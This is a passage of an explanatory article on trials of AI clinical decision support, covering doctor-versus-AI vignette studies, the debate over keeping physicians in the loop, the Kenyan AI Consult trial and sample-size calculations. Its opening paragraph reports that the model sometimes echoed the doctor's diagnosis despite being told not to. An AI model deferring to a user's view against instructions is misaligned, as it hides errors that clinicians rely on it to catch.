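The trial also revealed a problem with Rodman's preferred use of AI as a second opinion. In a later check of 58 cases, the AI's analysis included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor answered first, but only 3% of the time when the AI answered first. The model sometimes followed the doctor's view even though the researchers had told it not to. A second opinion that repeats the first is unlikely to reveal a mistake. One remedy would be to have the model analyze the case before it receives the doctor's answer, but hide its analysis until the doctor has finished.

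After doctors got a second opinion from the AI, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12.

### The dispute over keeping a doctor in the loop

In all three trials of physicians that Rodman co-wrote, the AI alone scored at least as high as the doctors who used it.

| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone | AI-alone answers graded |
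|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% | 18 |
| Goh and colleagues, management (means) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 25 |
| Everett and colleagues, diagnosis (means) | 75% | 85% AI first, 82% AI second | 87% | 30 |

The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue from results like these that once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, a doctor who checks its work is likely to make the result worse. Their *JAMA* essay of August 2026 is described in Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). They cite a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI, in which adding a person lowered performance where the AI was better, though people who were better than the AI improved by working with it. They attribute the worse results to people's tendency to override algorithms, which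 is strongest among experts, and to the loss of skills that doctors no longer practice.

If Emanuel and his co-authors are right, a trial that only compares doctors with AI to doctors without it could find a benefit but miss a larger one from AI alone, which is a good reason to include an AI-alone arm. Rodman's position on this is not entirely settled. His ARiSE network includes AI alone among its comparisons, but his 2026 paper with Laura Zwaan, summarized in *Human AI dyads need new evaluation models*, proposes testing whether a person and an AI together reason better than a person alone. The doctors with GPT-4 in the management trial would pass that test without showing that they added anything to GPT-4.

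The three trials only partly support the stronger claim that doctors make AI worse. In the first, the doctors scored clearly lower than GPT-4. In the other two, their scores did not differ significantly from the AI's, but the comparisons are imprecise because there were so few AI-alone answers. In the management trial, the data were compatible with the doctors scoring anywhere from 9 points below GPT-4 to 7 points above it. Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations. Two of the co-authors have a commercial interest in the answer, since Neal Khosla runs the AI healthcare company Curai Health and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

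Rodman replies that these comparisons leave out the doctor's part in producing the information. In his interview with Narang, published by JMIR, he said that replacing doctors was "not at all what I think it's capable of". A model answering a vignette starts from findings that a doctor has already gathered and selected. Schwamm, a physician interviewed for The New York Times' *A.I. Is Making Doctors Answer a Question* (2026), likewise said that a chatbot depends on the patient data it receives and cannot extract the data itself.

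This is a good argument against removing doctors altogether. It is weaker where a patient can supply the information in writing, as in the AMIE study, and Rodman agrees that models take a history well in words. It also leaves much of Emanuel's argument unanswered, because a doctor may be essential for collecting the facts and still do harm by overruling the model's conclusion. To test the two roles separately, researchers could have doctors gather the information for every patient, then randomly assign the final decision to the doctor or the model. Existing liability rules and regulations would make such a trial difficult with real patients.

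Another possibility is to divide the cases between AI and doctors. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes the work of Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School, who studied 227 radiologists and found that AI assistance did not improve their accuracy on average, partly because they gave its output too little weight. He proposes letting AI read the scans it is confident about and leaving the rest to doctors, who would see its advice only when they were unsure. Doctors would then not have to check every answer, but this depends on the AI being right when its confidence is high.

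Keeping a doctor in the loop does not guarantee safety either. In *Clinician in the loop* (2026), Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that the arrangement moves responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors, and that patients cannot rely on it as a failsafe. The Qazi trial supports the second point. Doctors may both override good advice and accept bad advice, so a trial needs to record both kinds of error as well as the average score.

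### Decisions without patients

These trials randomized people, but no patient received treatment in any of them. The doctors did not have to persuade anyone to have a test or deal with the consequences of ordering one.

Graders can credit a doctor for proposing a biopsy of a lung nodule or for asking whether the patient is likely to return, but they cannot find out whether the patient came back, whether the nodule was cancer or whether the biopsy caused a complication. Nobody knows how many missed cancers or complications, if any, a 6.5-point gain on the management cases would prevent.

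## The Kenyan clinic trial: measuring what happens to patients

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues followed more than 9,000 real patients for two weeks after they visited a clinic in Kenya. Their trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. Rodman is not a co-author, but this is the kind of study he asks for because the researchers randomly assigned clinicians to the AI and judged it mainly by what happened to their patients.

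The 16 clinics belong to Penda Health, a private network in and around Nairobi. Patients there usually see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree and often has no senior colleague to consult.

### How AI Consult works during a visit

The tool, AI Consult, runs inside the electronic record that the officers already use. According to Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, whenever an officer finishes a part of the record, such as the history, tests, diagnosis or prescriptions, the software sends everything written so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model's instructions include Kenyan treatment guidelines and examples of problems that deserve an alert. GPT-4o returns a color, a reason and a suggested action.

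Green shows a check mark, and yellow shows a bell that the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a window that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, though the officer can still leave the plan unchanged. An earlier version gave advice only on request, and officers used it in about 60% of visits.

In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), clinical officer Vyonne Njeri described a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose who she thought had a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast, and she heard a sound that led a specialist to diagnose a heart defect. This use is very close to the second-opinion role that Rodman favors.

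### Treatment failure with and without the AI

Between April 22 and July 16, 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to use the record with AI Consult and 51 to use it with the tool switched off. They enrolled 9,691 of the officers' patients and analyzed 9,347. The trial was cluster-randomized, with each officer's patients forming a cluster.

Research assistants telephoned patients three and 14 days after the visit, without knowing which officers had the AI. Treatment failure meant that a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event, which could range from an inappropriate prescription to death. Two Kenyan family physicians independently reviewed each reported problem without knowing the officer's group. An inappropriate prescription can count as a failure even if the patient recovers, so the measure is not purely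 a patient outcome.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08), where a value below 1 favors the AI. The data are compatible with a range from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase. Agweyu and colleagues convert this to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

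The raw percentages slightly favor the control group, but the adjusted ratio favors the AI. The adjustment accounts for differences between clinics and between officers, and the two groups were spread very unevenly across clinics. At the Pipeline clinic, 585 patients saw an officer without AI and 90 saw one with it, while at Zimmerman the numbers were 401 and 1,088. If the clinics with more AI patients had more failures for other reasons, the raw comparison would hide a benefit. A few officers with unusually many failures could have the same effect. Failure counts for each clinic and officer would help show whether either happened. Until those are available, the "23% decrease in treatment failures" that Michigan Public reported is best read as a statistical model's estimate that could be due to chance.

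The notes clearly improved. The physicians graded 2,000 of them, and officers with AI had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note. There was less evidence that specific actions improved, as neither the correct use of antibiotics nor the diagnosis of high blood pressure differed significantly. Officers prescribed antibiotics to 76% of feverish patients with AI and 79% without it, and they newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults assessed with AI and 5.5% without it.

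Spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower per patient with AI (95% interval 4 to 25 cents), and running the model cost 4 cents. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, and the 4 cents does not include building or maintaining the system. Spending may have been lower only because officers picked cheaper drugs.

Reviewers attributed none of the 33 hospital admissions and deaths to the tool. They examined 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. There was no sign of harm, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

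### Fewer errors, but no detected change in health

Penda had already tested AI Consult in 15 of its clinics, from January 30 to April 18, 2025. It gave the tool to half the clinicians at each clinic, using a method that Korom and colleagues describe as equivalent to random allocation. The study covered 39,849 visits, and independent physicians graded the records of 5,666. In the main study period, clinicians with AI made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the graders.

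When Penda called patients eight days later, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the other group said they were not feeling better. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients did not respond.

Treatment errors can fall without a visible change in patients' health. The published figures imply that graders found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without AI and 49% with it. Yet treatment failed for only about 2% of patients in the later trial, so most such errors probably do no harm that appears within two weeks. If treatment errors caused every failure, and the AI prevented harmful errors at the same 13% rate as other errors, failures would drop from 2.0% to about 1.75%, a difference of about one patient in 400. The drop could be larger if the AI is better at catching dangerous errors. In visits with a red alert about treatment, treatment errors fell by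 18%.

Good care can also raise the failure rate. Among patients given drugs that Korom and colleagues judged inappropriate, 7.9% sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those given only appropriate drugs. If an officer rightly withholds an antibiotic, more patients may return dissatisfied, and a return with unresolved symptoms counts as a failure in the trial.

Alastair Denniston, a co-author of the trial, favors the explanation that many primary care illnesses get better without much treatment. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, he said that even meaningful improvements in reasoning may produce only small changes in outcomes. If he is right, researchers should look for a benefit among sicker patients, and clinics would need another reason to use the tool for colds and minor infections.

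Officers may also have underused good advice. In the 1,000 visits with red alerts that the panel reviewed, they followed the advice fully in 19.5% and partly in 57.3%. The panel judged their decision about whether to follow it unjustified in 72%. In the earlier study, Penda coached clinicians and told them how they ranked against colleagues on leaving red alerts unresolved. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20% in the AI group. Before the coaching, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4%, which could have been chance. The trial added no incentives to use AI Consult, so its result applies to making the tool available. A trial that included coaching might turn out differently.

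The earlier study may have made a benefit harder to detect. It ended four days before the trial began, in nearly all the same clinics, and clinicians with AI had been learning to avoid triggering red alerts. Many of the same people probably took part in both, so some officers in the trial's control group may already have learned from the tool, which would narrow the difference between the groups.

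### Better notes or better care

The least favorable explanation is that the AI improved the officers' notes more than their care of patients. AI Consult checks the notes, and a grader who sees only those same notes cannot know what the officer missed or failed to write down. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, with 660 real visits at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria.

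A community health worker saw each patient, wrote a care plan, received comments from an LLM and revised the plan. A physician then examined the same patient independently and provided the treatment. Afterwards, the physician compared the health worker's original and revised plans without being told which was which. Because the health workers' plans did not determine treatment, the study measured the quality of decisions about real patients but not patient outcomes.

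The health workers said the AI helped them provide better care in 95% of visits, and they changed their prescriptions in 54%. The physicians who had examined the patients found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the revisions lowered that share by only 0.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Fewer of the revised plans left out a necessary drug, but more included a test of no clinical use.

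Academic doctors also graded the plans for 59 patients from the written record. These patients were chosen because the physician had rated the original plan as very harmful or the two plans as very different. The academics found an error rate 16 percentage points lower in the revised plans than in the originals. The physicians who had met those patients found a drop of 4 points, which could have been chance. Much of the disagreement seems to concern untreated high blood pressure. The academics may have understood the long-term risk better, or the treating physicians may have known that a patient was unlikely to stick to more aggressive treatment.

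Laboratory tests provided a check independent of opinion. After the AI's comments, health workers ordered 27 more tests for anemia and 15 more for urinary infection, and only one extra test of each kind was positive. They also dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive.

This is a strong reason not to treat better-rated notes as a substitute for better health. It does not prove that the Kenyan improvement was only in the notes, since the two studies used different tools and staff. The Nigerian study used the older GPT-4, according to the replication package by Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues (2026). In the World Bank version of their paper, Abaluck and colleagues conclude that such tools are "not yet a public health priority" in low- and middle-income countries.

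### How many patients a trial needs

Agweyu and colleagues planned their trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. Their final estimate was closer to a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, which is much harder to detect. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the effect is real, the number of patients in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

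Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with AI. With 0.020 and 0.015, the formula gives about 10,800 patients per group.

That would be enough if patients' results were independent. But patients of the same officer tend to have somewhat similar results, so each additional patient adds less information. The intra-cluster correlation measures this similarity. With about 94 patients per officer and an assumed correlation of 0.01, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + (94 − 1) × 0.01 = 1.93, to about 20,800 per group. The table applies the same factor to other differences.

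| Change to detect | Patients per group, if independent | Patients per group, with clustering |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 | 4,500 |
| 2.0% to 1.5% | 10,800 | 20,800 |
| 2.0% to 1.75% | 46,200 | 89,200 |
| 0.4% to 0.3% | 54,700 | 105,700 |
| 10% to 7.5% | 2,000 | 3,900 |

With about 4,700 patients per group, the trial was large enough to detect a halving of the rate. On the same assumptions, it had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a fall to 1.5%, so its result is weak evidence against a benefit of that size.

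Keeping the trial open longer would not have solved the problem. With a correlation of 0.01, even an unlimited number of patients from 51 officers would provide no more information than about 5,100 independent patients. Detecting a fall to 1.5% would take at least 108 officers per group, and about 220 if each saw 94 patients. Penda has little more than 100 officers in total, so such a trial would have to include other clinic networks.

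### Objections to randomized trials

Death and hospital admission matter most, but they affected only 0.3% to 0.4% of the Kenyan patients. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The researchers considered extending their trial to look for a reduction in serious events, but decided against it because of the size and cost.

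A small study without a comparison group is much cheaper, but it cannot be used to answer the same question. Google's AMIE study, for example, analyzed only 98 patients. Rodman helped lead the study, was a visiting researcher at Google for part of that time, and was one of the two doctors who graded AMIE's diagnoses. None of the 100 chats was stopped, but the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. Clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, and Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test how AMIE would handle one. The study did reveal practical problems that researchers would want to fix before a large trial, such as chats that failed for technical reasons.

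Models also change faster than researchers can publish. The Kenyan results appeared 11 months after enrollment ended, and newer models already outperformed GPT-4o by then. Agweyu and colleagues describe their findings as a benchmark for a particular time. The AMIE team switched to a faster Gemini model halfway through their study because the original was responding slowly.

One solution is to test the workflow rather than a fixed model. AI Consult works with any general-purpose model, so a randomized trial could compare officers who have the tool, whatever model it currently uses, with officers who don't. The researchers would have to record which model handled each visit, because the average result across several models might not be accurate for any of them. Some findings should still apply after the model is replaced. Most of GPT-4o's red alerts were already sound, and while a better model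 might catch problems that GPT-4o missed, it would not by itself make officers act on the alerts.

Building trials into record systems can reduce their cost, partly because randomization can be automated. Penda could switch AI Consult on or off for each officer's login, and the notes were already in the system. But researchers still have to pay for follow-up to find out what happened to patients. Penda's routine calls reached about 39% of patients in the earlier study, while the trial's research assistants lost touch with only about 1%.

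Waiting for a trial can cause harm. During the earlier study, AI Consult also ran in the comparison group, but clinicians there could not see its alerts. A young adult in that group with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after a visit in which the tool had generated several red alerts. Korom and colleagues judged that the death might have been preventable. An infant in the AI group also died after red alerts, but the alerts did not always appear on the screen at that time, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. Neither case shows how many lives the tool would save. A clinic that doesn't know whether a tool works can give it to a random half of the staff, so that some patients benefit immediately if it works and the others are protected if it doesn't. Enrollment in the trial took only 12 weeks, so faster publication would have removed most of the delay.

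Not every use of AI needs a trial of this size. In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026), Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues propose testing in stages. They reanalyzed Bean's study to find out why people using chatbots did much worse than the models alone. Replacing the doctors' descriptions with patients' own questions lowered accuracy from 95% to 83%, and back-and-forth conversation lowered it further, to 64%. Researchers can find those losses by studying conversations. Measuring the remaining drop of 30 points requires an experiment with users, because it depends on what they do with the answers.

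By the same logic, health systems could reserve large outcome trials for uses where a mistake could be serious. Those trials may also need fewer patients, because bad outcomes are more common in such cases. Detecting a one-quarter reduction in bad outcomes takes about 3,900 patients per group when 10% of patients have one, compared with 20,800 when 2% do. But this approach could miss small effects in low-risk care, which can add up. Penda handles about 400,000 visits a year. If the trial's results applied to all of them, the tool could prevent about 5,200 treatment failures a year or cause 400.
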